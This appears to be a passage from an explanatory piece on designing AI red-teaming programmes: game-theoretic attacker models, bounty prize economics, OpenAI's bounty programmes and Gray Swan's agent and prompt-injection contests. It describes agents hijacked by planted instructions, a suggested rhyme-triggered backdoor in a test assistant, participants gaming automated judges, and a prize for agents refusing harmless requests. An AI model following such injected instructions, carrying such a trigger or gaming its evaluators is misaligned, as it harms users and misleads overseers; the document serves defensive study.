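
The 5 is the skilled attackers' 10% share times the loss of 50. The middle formula is lowest at its left edge, so the best choice is *x* = 1/6. Here it is beside two other plans that a developer might find natural:

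| Plan | *x* | Share of all attacks that succeed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to both types | 1/6 | 77% | 1.58 |
| Make both routes equally hard | 1/2 | 50% | 2.95 |
| Plan for casual attackers alone | 2/3 | 37% | 3.63 |

The best plan has by far the highest attack success rate. It lets casual attackers through five times in six because they do little damage, and puts most of the protection on the targets skilled attackers prefer. If the developer's testers were all like casual attackers, they would report an 83% success rate under the best plan and 33% under the worst of the three, so the developer would probably choose the worst. To avoid this, the developer needs some testers who attack through documents as skilfully as a skilled attacker would, and needs to weight each success by the damage it would do.

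### What the model needs to know

At exactly *x* = 1/6, skilled attackers gain equally from both routes, and the loss of 1.58 assumes that they choose documents. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) also resolves ties in the leader's favour, which guarantees that a best strategy exists. A real developer should set *x* slightly above 1/6, because the loss is about 1.60 at 0.17, but at 0.16 skilled attackers switch to chat and the loss rises to 4.96.

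This jump makes the answer very sensitive to the attackers' payoffs. If a document success is worth 8 to skilled attackers instead of 10, they won't switch to documents until *x* passes 1/5. A developer that chose 1/6 would then lose 4.92 per attack, three times what it expected. Choosing *x* = 1/4 would raise the expected loss to about 1.9, but would keep skilled attackers away from chat as long as they valued a document success at more than 6. A developer unsure of the payoffs should accept the higher expected loss to get a margin like this.

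The type probabilities matter less in this example. The best *x* is 1/6 when skilled attackers make up more than about 2% of the total, because each of their successes does so much damage. Below that share, it is 2/3. A developer could therefore be wrong by a factor of four about how many skilled attackers it faces and still choose correctly, but this won't be true in every game.

The model also assumes that attackers respond rationally. If skilled attackers instead split evenly between chat and documents out of habit, half of their attacks succeed at any *x*, and the developer can only reduce the damage from casual attackers. The best plan then becomes *x* = 2/3, with a loss of 2.80, compared with 3.25 for *x* = 1/6.

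Real attackers vary in how much they adapt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy Anthropic's models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But OpenAI found that attackers mostly added AI to their existing methods. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* models the attacker as a search algorithm that looks for its best response, which may be realistic for automated attacks but less so for casual human attackers.

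Attackers must also be able to observe the protection. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines cases where they may not be able to. In one class of games, the leader's best strategy is the same whether or not attackers can observe it, and this is also true here. If skilled attackers can't see *x*, the equilibrium still has *x* = 1/6, but they use chat 41% of the time and the developer's loss rises to 2.95. The developer would therefore gain by letting them see that documents are well protected but still worth attacking. The leader's best strategy can depend on whether attackers observe it when one attacker can hit several targets, as someone attacking an AI system usually can.

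Developers rarely know any of these numbers at the start. Most research on learning in these games assumes that the leader already knows what every type of attacker wants. Bollini and colleagues consider this assumption unreasonable and ask what a leader can learn from repeated play when it knows neither the payoffs nor the probabilities.

How well the leader can learn depends on what it sees after each round. If it sees only the attack, in some games every learning method does badly for an extremely long time. In these games, protection works only within one tiny range of strategies, and every strategy outside it produces the same observations, which therefore don't help the leader find that range. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the total loss from learning can be on the order of 2⁶⁴. If the leader also learns which type attacked, there is a method whose average loss per round, compared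 with the best strategy, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds.

The bad result concerns the worst possible games, and a real developer may face an easier one. It is still a good reason to investigate who is behind an attack as well as how it worked. Anthropic linked the copying campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, request details and information from industry partners. Such evidence is much harder to get for a single poisoned document from an anonymous sender.

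Even with complete information, large versions of the game are hard to solve. One method is to take each combination of responses, find the values of *x* that would produce it, and choose the best of them. The example has only four combinations, one of which never occurs, but with ten types and ten possible attacks there are ten billion. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

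An organiser can still use a small version with three or four attacker types and a range for each number. Testers can supply the success rates for each route, and the organiser can get some idea from past incidents of who attacks and what they want. If the developer can't estimate the attackers' payoffs at all, it can use the worst-case reasoning from the zero-sum game and choose *x* = 1/2. It then loses 2.95 per attack whichever routes the attackers choose.

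## Deciding how many testers to invite and how to pay them

If an organiser offers a prize that anyone can try for, thousands of people may enter but only a few may actually search for flaws. Testers do the work only if the prize seems likely to repay it, and each extra rival makes that less likely.

### Who decides to search

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) describes this choice as a game. A developer invites *n* testers to look for one flaw and offers a prize *V*. Each tester knows their own cost of searching, which may include money they could have earned elsewhere, but not anyone else's. A tester who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*, regardless of how the others do. If several testers find it, the developer gives the whole prize to one of them, chosen at random.

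In equilibrium, testers search if their cost is below a threshold, *c*\*. If *F* is the share of testers with costs below *c*\*, the threshold follows in four steps:

1. Each invited tester searches with probability *F*, and so finds the flaw with probability *qF*. All *n* fail with probability (1 − *qF*)ⁿ, so someone finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ.
2. The developer pays *V* once if anyone finds the flaw, so the testers together expect *V*[1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ].
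3. On average *nF* testers search, and all of them have the same chance of winning. Each searcher therefore expects *V*[1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ] / (*nF*).
4. A tester whose cost is exactly *c*\* just breaks even, so:

*c*\* = *V*[1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ] / (*nF*)

*F* depends on *c*\*, so *c*\* appears on both sides of the equation. A higher threshold brings in more rivals and lowers each searcher's expected reward, so only one value of *c*\* satisfies the equation. A larger prize or a flaw that is easier to find raises the threshold, and inviting more testers lowers it.

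### Why an unlimited crowd can miss the flaw

Suppose the lowest cost any tester faces is $1,000, *q* is 0.2 and the prize is $10,000. As the developer invites more people, competition drives out everyone except testers whose costs are very close to $1,000. If κ is the average number who still search, the chance that they all miss the flaw tends to e^(−0.2κ), and the break-even condition becomes:

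1,000 = 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.2κ)) / κ

The solution is about eight searchers, who together find the flaw 80% of the time. If 20 people searched, the chance would rise to about 98%, but each would expect to win less than $500 for $1,000 worth of work. So even if the developer invited a million people, only about eight would search, and one time in five nobody would find the flaw.

With an unlimited crowd, the result depends on the prize:

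| Prize | Average number who search | Chance of discovery | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or less | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| $7,500 | 4.4 | 58% | $4,400 |
| $10,000 | 8.0 | 80% | $8,000 |
| $20,000 | 19.6 | 98% | $19,600 |

A prize of $5,000 attracts nobody because even a tester with no rivals would win it only one time in five, and the expected $1,000 would only cover the cost of searching. With a larger prize, testers join the search until each expects only to break even, so the expected payout is always $1,000 per tester who searches.

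Doubling the prize from $10,000 to $20,000 raises the expected payout by about $11,600 and the chance of finding the flaw by 18 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if missing the flaw would cost the developer more than about $63,000. For a flaw that would cost $200,000, the best prize is about $18,900, which leaves a 2.5% chance that nobody finds it. At that prize, one more searcher would cost $1,000 and reduce the expected loss by the same amount (2.5% × 0.2 × $200,000).

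The result changes if some people would search without pay, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the credit. Gersbach and colleagues compare two groups in which each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. With a $10,000 prize and search costs spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, ten invited testers find the flaw 78% of the time and a hundred find it 99% of the time. If every cost is $2,500 higher, the figures fall to 48% and 74%, and no number of testers can raise them above 80%. Public credit can therefore improve the chance of finding the flaw beyond what inviting more testers could achieve.

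### When inviting more testers lowers the chance

Inviting more testers can make discovery less likely. Suppose anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw, the prize is $10,000, and searching costs most testers close to $10,000. In an example of this kind from *Crowdsearch*, two invited testers each search with probability 17%, and the chance of discovery is 31.1%. With four, each expects more competition and searches with probability 8%, so the chance of discovery falls to 29.2%. It starts to rise again with a fifth tester.

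Extra invitations can hurt only if the flaw is easy enough to find, and that threshold depends on the testers' costs. If costs are spread evenly from zero, the paper's formula implies that each searcher must find the flaw more than about 72% of the time before extra invitations can hurt. If costs bunch together as in the example, the threshold drops to about 9%. An organiser who knows little about testers' costs can't rule the problem out, but a loss of two percentage points is a weak reason to turn people away.

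Hired experts can discourage outside testers in the same way. In the example with two invited testers, suppose the developer adds a salaried expert who has an 11% chance of finding the flaw and competes for the same prize. The chance of discovery falls from 31.1% to 29.2%, because the outsiders try less hard, and that loss outweighs the expert's contribution. The developer can avoid this by keeping the expert out of the competition and paying an outsider who finds the flaw even if the expert found it too. The chance of discovery then rises to 39%.

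The work of reading reports is a better reason to limit the number of testers. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty program into a public scheme and a private one. The crowdsearch model leaves out this work because it assumes that testers report only real flaws.

### One prize or several

A developer with a fixed prize budget is most likely to get a flaw found if it offers all of it as a single prize. The developer pays a second prize only if at least two testers find the flaw, so moving money from the first prize to a second lowers each tester's expected winnings, and fewer testers will search.

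The highest chance of discovery may still be a bad bargain for the developer. In another example from the paper, two testers have costs spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, a searcher always finds the flaw, and finding it is worth $20,000. The first two rows show the paper's comparison, and the other two apply the same formulas to smaller prizes:

| Prizes | Chance of discovery | Expected payout | Developer's expected gain |
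|---|---|---|---|
| One of $10,000 | 89% | $8,889 | $8,889 |
| $7,500 and $2,500 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |
| One of $8,571 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |
| One of $6,667 | 75% | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Splitting the $10,000 helps the developer here only because $10,000 was too much to offer. A single prize of $8,571 has the same effect as the split, and an even smaller one is better for the developer. A developer free to choose the amount therefore loses nothing by offering one prize. The next section covers other reasons to offer several prizes in contests that rank their entrants.

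### Planting a flaw to attract testers

Testers may stay away because they doubt that there is anything to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that the developer plant a flaw and offer a reward for finding it. Finding the planted flaw has no value to the developer, but testers who come for it may find real flaws too.

Suppose again that two testers have search costs spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and a tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Finding it is worth $20,000 to the developer, who can promise at most $5,000 in prizes. A $1,000 prize for the real flaw is worth no more than $250 to a tester, who has only a 25% chance of finding it, while a $1,000 prize for a planted flaw that every searcher will find is worth up to $1,000.

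If the developer offers the whole $5,000 for the real flaw, only testers with costs below $1,212 search. They find the flaw, if it exists, 12% of the time, and the developer's expected gain is about $880. Offering about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for the planted one raises the threshold to $2,222, the chance of discovery to 21% and the expected gain to about $1,110. (The paper splits the money differently, $2,857 and $2,143, but by its own formulas this attracts slightly more testers than is best.)

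One planted flaw is enough. Its only purpose is to attract testers, and money spent on a harder flaw would attract fewer of them than the same money spent on the easiest one.

Planting flaws helps when the developer values real flaws highly, thinks they probably exist, and has a tight budget. The budget in this model limits the prizes the developer promises, which can be much more than it expects to pay. In the example, planting helps only if that limit is below about $9,400. Above that, a reward for the real flaw can attract the best number of testers on its own, so a large AI company that can afford to promise more has little need for planted flaws.

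The proposal also assumes that a tester puts in one fixed amount of effort and looks for every flaw. Real testers can stop at any time. If the planted flaw takes an hour to find and a real one takes a month, some will collect the payment for the planted flaw and leave, just as the tester in the earlier example preferred the minor flaw to the severe one.

Testers also need proof that the developer planted the flaw it claims to have planted. Otherwise a developer could call a real flaw artificial to pay less for it, or advertise a planted flaw that doesn't exist. A notary could confirm the planting. With a commitment scheme, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered software before the search and reveals the software afterwards, so anyone can check that the two match. A zero-knowledge proof could show before the search that a flaw exists without revealing where it is,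 but such proofs are still hard to produce for practical software.

A tester who has found the planted flaw has shown some skill, so the developer can read that tester's other reports first. This could save a lot of work. Gersbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than a quarter of the reports on major bounty platforms were valid. If each report costs $500 to check, the developer spends more than $2,000 on checking for every valid one. Planted flaws can also help estimate what testers missed, which a later section covers.

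The developer could put a fake secret in a test copy of its AI email assistant and train the copy to reveal the secret to anyone who writes in rhyme. The developer should keep this weakness out of the public product, where an attacker might find a way to extract real secrets with it.

### Evidence from software bounties

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using data up to early 2016. The number of flaws found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers. The paper's formula implies that a programme with twice as many researchers finds 2.14 times as many flaws.

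This result may not show that larger crowds help, because the data come from records of rewards and so probably leave out researchers who found nothing. A programme with more flaws to find would then have more researchers on record, even if inviting extra people did not help. The result is also consistent with the crowdsearch model, because that model assumes everyone is looking for the same flaw, while a programme with hundreds of flaws can keep many people busy.

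The better-supported finding is that individual researchers run out of flaws they can find. Within a single programme, rewards grew as a researcher found more flaws, but the chance of finding that many fell by more than enough to offset this. By the tenth flaw, the study's measure of expected payoff was about 35% of its value for the first. Across all programmes combined, the same measure rose by about half. Researchers therefore do better by moving to other programmes, and they did so. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each.

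Programmes also receive fewer valid reports as they age. In its tenth week, a typical programme received them at about 40% of its initial rate. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting newcomers over trying to keep researchers who have already done well, and publicising major updates, which give testers new material to attack.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, add hostile hackers to the contest. In their model, *n* invited experts race *m* attackers to find a severe flaw, and only the first finder gains. Each expert chooses how hard to search:

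effort = *K*(*r* + *p*) / [*d*(*n* + *m*)]

*K* is the probability that the flaw exists, *r* is what the credit for finding it is worth to the expert, *p* is the bounty, and *d* measures how burdensome effort is. With ten attackers, raising the number of experts from five to ten cuts each expert's effort by a quarter but raises their combined effort by half. It also cuts each attacker's effort by a quarter, since attackers are less likely to find the flaw first.

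This formula adds the value a tester places on reputation to the cash reward, so an expert who values the credit at $3,000 will work as hard for a $7,000 bounty as someone who wants only money will for $10,000.

Gal-Or and colleagues conclude from a theoretical model that a private programme should always invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects. This limit will rarely matter to the developer of a popular chatbot, which may face thousands of attackers. With AI, testers who find a jailbreak first also may not stop attackers, who can still use a variation if the developer blocks only the reported wording. Judging by their model, the best bounty would go up if AI tools lowered attackers' costs more than testers' costs.

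### What carries over to AI

The software models assume that everyone can agree what the flaw is and who found it first. This is usually possible for a missing password check but much harder for harmful behaviour, where a thousand differently worded prompts may produce the same forbidden answer, or may produce it only one time in ten.

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but nothing for model safety issues, which researchers were asked to report through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

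OpenAI has since started paying for reports of some AI behaviour. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents if the report shows plausible and material harm, but it excludes jailbreaks. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn.

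The 50% rule makes a report easy to check, but it leaves out serious attacks, such as an injection that works 40% of the time and that an attacker could send to many users.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme, the Bio Bounty, limited to biological risks. Applicants must describe their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, a general method that defeats a biosafety challenge set in advance. The challenge provides a clear test for a behaviour that is otherwise hard to define, but it gives testers little reason to look for dangers outside it.

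The bounty increase of November 2026 was for security flaws in OpenAI's software, not for harmful model behaviour. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The three programmes now compare as follows:

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Flaws in software such as ChatGPT and Codex | $30,000 for critical flaws; $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
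| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, some other harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | Anyone |
| Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat the set challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

OpenAI may move a report between the security and safety programmes, so how it classifies a flaw can change the maximum reward by a factor of four or more. In the earlier worked example, an unlimited crowd finds the flaw 58% of the time for $7,500 and more than 99% of the time for $30,000. Real costs will differ, but testers who choose work by pay have a strong reason to look for software flaws instead of ways to hijack agents.

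Some of the November terms fit the evidence from HackerOne better than others. OpenAI will set aside bonuses for short campaigns on newly launched features, which is close to what Maillart and colleagues recommend. But its new five-tier loyalty scheme gives the largest bonuses to researchers who stay. This may retain people who know the products well, but does less to attract people with new ideas.

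OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports, such as those that reliably demonstrate the flaw. It applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. Without this backdating, testers who expected an increase would have had a reason to delay their reports.

The company announced at the same time that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would test its defences alongside its own staff. OpenAI says they will use its models for this testing. Hired testers who find flaws first can discourage a crowd from taking part, but higher bounties encourage more people to take part.

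The crowdsearch model also assumes that testers succeed or fail independently, which is less likely to hold when they share AI tools. The eight searchers in the worked example find the flaw 80% of the time because each has a separate 20% chance. If all eight relied on the same automated attacker, they might all succeed or all fail, and the chance of finding the flaw could be close to 20%. An organiser should therefore prefer eight testers with different methods to 50 who run the same tool.

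### Choosing how to pay

Suppose an organiser wants 20 testers to search, each with a cost of $1,000 and a 20% chance of finding the flaw. It could pay each of them a fixed fee of $1,000, pay $5,000 to everyone who finds the flaw, or offer about $20,200 to one finder. All three plans let the testers just break even, cost $20,000 on average and find the flaw 99% of the time. The organiser can therefore choose mainly by the behaviour each scheme encourages:

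| Scheme | What earns money | Behaviour it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per finding | Every valid report, even of a flaw someone else has reported | Thorough reporting, without a race | Testers may split one flaw into several reports |
| First-finder prize | The first valid report of each flaw | Speed, and searching where others don't | Hasty reports; testers avoid crowded targets |
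| Fixed fee | Agreed hours or tasks | Covering the whole assigned area, including dull parts | Little reason to try one more difficult attack |
| Grant | A convincing proposal | New methods and long projects | The work may not test the organiser's system at all |

**Pay per finding** is risky with an open crowd, because every tester who finds the same flaw is paid in full. If a hundred testers with the same costs turned up, about 20 would find the flaw, and the developer would owe them $100,000 in total for a single repair. The scheme works better with a small invited group. Most bounties avoid the problem by paying only the first person to report each flaw.

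Of the four schemes, only **fixed fees** pay a tester directly for trying an attack and reporting that it failed. They are useful when the organiser needs evidence about the whole system and not just a list of flaws. But the organiser has to check the work, since a careless tester may also find nothing. A log of the attacks each tester tried would help.

**Grants** take effort to award. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company reviewed over a thousand applications to its Cybersecurity Grant Program in two years and funded 28 projects, on subjects such as prompt injection. Grants suit questions that nobody yet has a good test for, because a researcher can spend months building one without having to find a flaw.

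The company with the email assistant could combine these schemes. It could pay a security firm a fixed fee to attack every booking tool, give a university lab a grant to develop tests in Hindi, and offer a first-finder prize for any email that makes the assistant send a test user's private data to a stranger. The prize has a clear winning condition, whereas a prize for harmful answers in Hindi would first need the lab to define which answers count as harmful.

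## Dividing the search and judging the attacks

The security firm, the university lab and the bounty hunters could each test a different part of the email assistant, or they could all attack the whole product. They need to know whether they may share their findings, and someone has to decide which of their attacks worked. These choices affect how many flaws the testers find and what their success rates mean.

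### Separate or overlapping territories

Suppose ten testers have ten days each to search a system with ten parts, and each part has one flaw. The organiser could give each tester one part for all ten days, or have every tester spend one day on each part. Both plans give each part ten days of searching. If testers were interchangeable and each day had the same chance of finding a flaw, both plans would find the same number of flaws on average.

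Real testers have blind spots. Suppose a tester has only a 40% chance of being able to spot any given flaw, and someone who can spot it has a 50% chance of finding it each day. With one tester per part, nobody finds a flaw if the tester assigned to that part can't spot it, so the group finds about four of the ten flaws. If everyone searches everywhere, each tester has a 20% chance of finding each flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the group finds about 8.9 flaws. It also submits about 20 reports, about 11 of them duplicates.

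Separate territories do better when a part takes time to learn. If testers need two days with each part before any attack can work, they find nothing by spending one day on each, but if each spends ten days on one part, the group still finds about four flaws. The group does better than either if each tester takes two parts for five days each, finding 5.8 flaws with about one duplicate. The company with the email assistant might therefore give the booking tools to one or two firms that have time to study them, and let everyone try the emails, which need little preparation.

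Giving each tester a separate area also makes their results hard to compare. If the firm finds six flaws in the booking tools and the lab finds one when testing in Hindi, the tools may be weaker or the firm may be better at finding flaws. Having both teams test some of the same areas helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Secrecy, timing and the target

The other choices involve similar trade-offs. "Sealed" work here means testers keep their findings from one another, and a "shared board" means everyone can read them.

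| Choice | Coverage | Duplication | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed work | Many independent ideas, but nobody can build on them | High | Better, since one tester's discovery doesn't help the others |
| Shared board | Testers can extend an attack or move elsewhere, but may all follow one idea | Low if they move elsewhere | Worse, since later results depend on earlier ones |
| One long period | Time for difficult attacks, but attention may drift to easy targets | Rises as the easy flaws run out | Good if every target is there from the start |
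| Waves | Each new set of scenarios gets attention | Falls when new material arrives | Good only within a wave |
| Named models | Testers can use public knowledge of each product | Many may try the same published attacks | Worse, since famous models may attract more effort |
| Anonymised models | Effort spreads more evenly, with less use of public knowledge | Testers may unknowingly repeat known attacks | Better |
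| Frozen target | Misses flaws that updates introduce | Easy to recognise | Good |
| Changing target | Includes new flaws | Hard to tell an old flaw from a new one | Poor |

Contests that pay for every successful attack usually require participants to keep their attacks secret, because otherwise hundreds of people could earn money from one idea. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the rules of a 2025 contest, required participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended. An organiser can still reduce wasted effort by publishing which targets have been successfully attacked, but not how. A hired team paid fixed fees has less need for secrecy, since nobody loses money when a colleague reuses an attack.

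Some organisers tell participants what they are attacking. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) listed the defences in the contest, so entrants could design attacks against them. This tests a defence harder, which is useful if real attackers can find out which defence is in use. Keeping the models anonymous suits organisers who want to compare them without participants' opinions of the brands affecting the result.

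Keeping the target the same for every attack means controlling its memory and context as well as its model. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Fernando Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it leak a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also became more suspicious of a whole batch if the first few emails were obvious attacks. Irarrázaval then had it process each email in a fresh context.

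Early and late participants had therefore attacked different targets, and some had faced a more suspicious assistant than a single attacker would. Irarrázaval had also told Fiu not to reply to emails, which made a leak less likely. The result is encouraging for that assistant, but dividing zero by 6,000 does not give its failure rate.

### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan ran its agent challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan's first contest, the previous autumn, had drawn 631 participants and 100,000 attempts.

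The targets were AI agents running on 22 models from eight developers, including some unreleased ones. Participants saw only anonymous names, and trying to identify a model could get them disqualified. They tried to make the agents break their own rules in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that was forbidden to show a patient someone else's records. In another, a calendar assistant had to resist planted instructions to delete the user's events. New scenarios arrived in four weekly waves, partly to give latecomers a chance.

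The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the prizes, which came to $171,800. The contest called a successful attack a "break":

| Prize | Total | What it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most breaks | $86,000 | Breaking as many agents in as many ways as possible |
| Pools shared among all breaks | $45,000 | Carrying on even without a chance of winning |
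| $300 for the first person to break a model on every behaviour in a wave | $25,800 | Attacking every model, including the strong ones |
| Finding harmless requests that agents refused | $10,000 | Exposing agents that were safe only because they were unhelpful |
| $100 for each of 50 first-time winners | $5,000 | Bringing in new people |

The leaderboards counted a participant's break only once for each combination of model and target behaviour. This rewarded breadth but gave nothing extra for a second, different way of breaking the same combination. The quickest way to score was often to try a successful attack on every other model. An organiser who wants variety can pay for it instead. In Gray Swan's much smaller *DEF CON 33* contest, human judges awarded four $250 prizes for the attacks they found most interesting. Such a contest may produce better ideas, but its success rate would mean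 little.

**Judging.** Nobody could have read 1.8 million attempts, so software made the first decision. For some behaviours, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as editing another user's record. For others, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority. Some behaviours were judged both ways. A participant whose submission failed could appeal a limited number of times a day to a stronger model, and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April, four days before the end, that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as a second judge.

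Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because participants have no reason to report an attack that the judges wrongly accepted. Zou and colleagues found several wrongly accepted attacks when they read a sample. One behaviour required the agent to write in French against its instructions, and a participant passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Others supplied the forbidden content themselves in code and had the agent return it. The number of real breaks is therefore probably somewhat lower than 62,000, though Zou and colleagues don't estimate how common such cases were.

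Automated judges can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk on contests between attackers and defenders, Jain warns that simple judges often count a safe refusal as a successful attack. An organiser can estimate how often judges wrongly accept or reject attacks by having people check a random sample of both decisions. Zou and colleagues also recommend testing the rules before the contest and showing the judges examples that meet the letter of a rule but not its purpose.

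**Results.** Participants broke every model on every behaviour. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Violation | Attacks typed by the user | Attacks planted in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Pursuing a forbidden goal | 7.0 | Not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

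Agents were most likely to resist a request for a prohibited action when the user typed it and least likely when it was planted in outside material. This is a good reason to spend more on testing the email assistant against planted instructions than against what its users might type. Differences between scenarios may explain part of the gap, since each example that Zou and colleagues publish allows only one route of attack.

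The overall average success rate was 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, and a session could probably contain several attempts.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported the contest described earlier, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attackers succeeded in 3.2% of their 271,588 attempts, close to the 3.4% of the 2025 challenge if both figures count attempts. Someone who compared the 3.2% with the published 12.7% would wrongly conclude that agents had become four times as hard to break.

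This contest was also on Gray Swan's platform. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000, or about $4.60 per successful attack, compared with $2.80 in 2025. It covered 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as an email service, 15 in which it wrote code, and eight in which it operated a computer through the screen. Four scenarios ran in a pilot wave, which is not included in the results, and the other 37 ran in two main waves.

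Each participant saw a different random set of names for the models. The menu listed the names alphabetically and selected the first by default, so people who kept the default were spread roughly evenly over the models. If everyone had seen the same names, they would all have had the same default model, and a rumour that "Model C is easy" could have led everyone to choose that model.

In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. One was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The other was a language model that scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the message hid the attack from the user. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

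The two judges measure different things. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the second judge, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about 17 times Claude's for full success but about eight times for the harmful action alone. An organiser should report both figures, because a user who has lost money may care little whether the assistant mentioned it afterwards.

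Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to turn off any filters that normally surround their models. The contest therefore tested the models alone, and a deployed system that uses one of them with filters could resist attacks much better.

### Why the success rates do not rank models cleanly

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attack success rates differed sharply across the 13 models, and suggests that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of different models. That is reasonable for large differences, but smaller ones can come from how people behaved during the contest, so success rates may not reliably rank models that scored close together.

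Participants chose which models to attack, and some models received far more attempts than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. However, Dziemian and colleagues report that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that attacks were not clearly more successful on models with more attackers.

This reply leaves out differences in skill. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model's success rate depends heavily on how much time those 50 spent on it. Suppose skilled people succeed in 10% of attempts and everyone else in 1%, and two models are equally hard to break. If skilled people make 80% of the attempts on one model and 20% on the other, the success rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%, even if the same number of people attack each model.

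For the same reason, the published margins of error are too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues put the success rate in tool-use scenarios at 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Such a narrow interval is justified only if the attempts were independent, but a few dozen people made most of them, often by varying the same attack, in only 18 scenarios.

**Learning between models.** A participant who needs 40 attempts to develop an attack on one model may then break four others on the first try. The first model's attack success rate is then 2.5% and the others' is 100%, though all five may be equally weak. Keeping participants' work hidden from each other does not prevent this, because people can still learn from their own attacks. Giving the models random default names helps, because it varies which model people practise on.

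Models that join late face participants who have already practised. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3, which entered the 2025 challenge near the end. In the second contest, GPT-5.1 joined at the start of the second main wave, so its figures come only from that wave's scenarios. The fairest comparison would use only results from that wave for every model.

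The conditions also varied between models. Three of the 13 could not process images, so they skipped the computer scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 could reason at length before answering, but most models could not. This may have affected the results, because a later test found Kimi K2 somewhat harder to attack when it could reason first.

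That later test shows how much the ranking depends on the method. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same 2,679 attacks, all of which had already succeeded once, against every model that could handle the scenario, which removes differences in effort. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to break, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest in the contest, was no longer last. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time against it, 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

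Replaying attacks also introduces bias. The replayed set contained 344 attacks that had broken Gemini and only 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, so it consisted mostly of attacks that work on weaker models. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken. During the contest, each attack had been judged on a single response, so some successes were partly luck.

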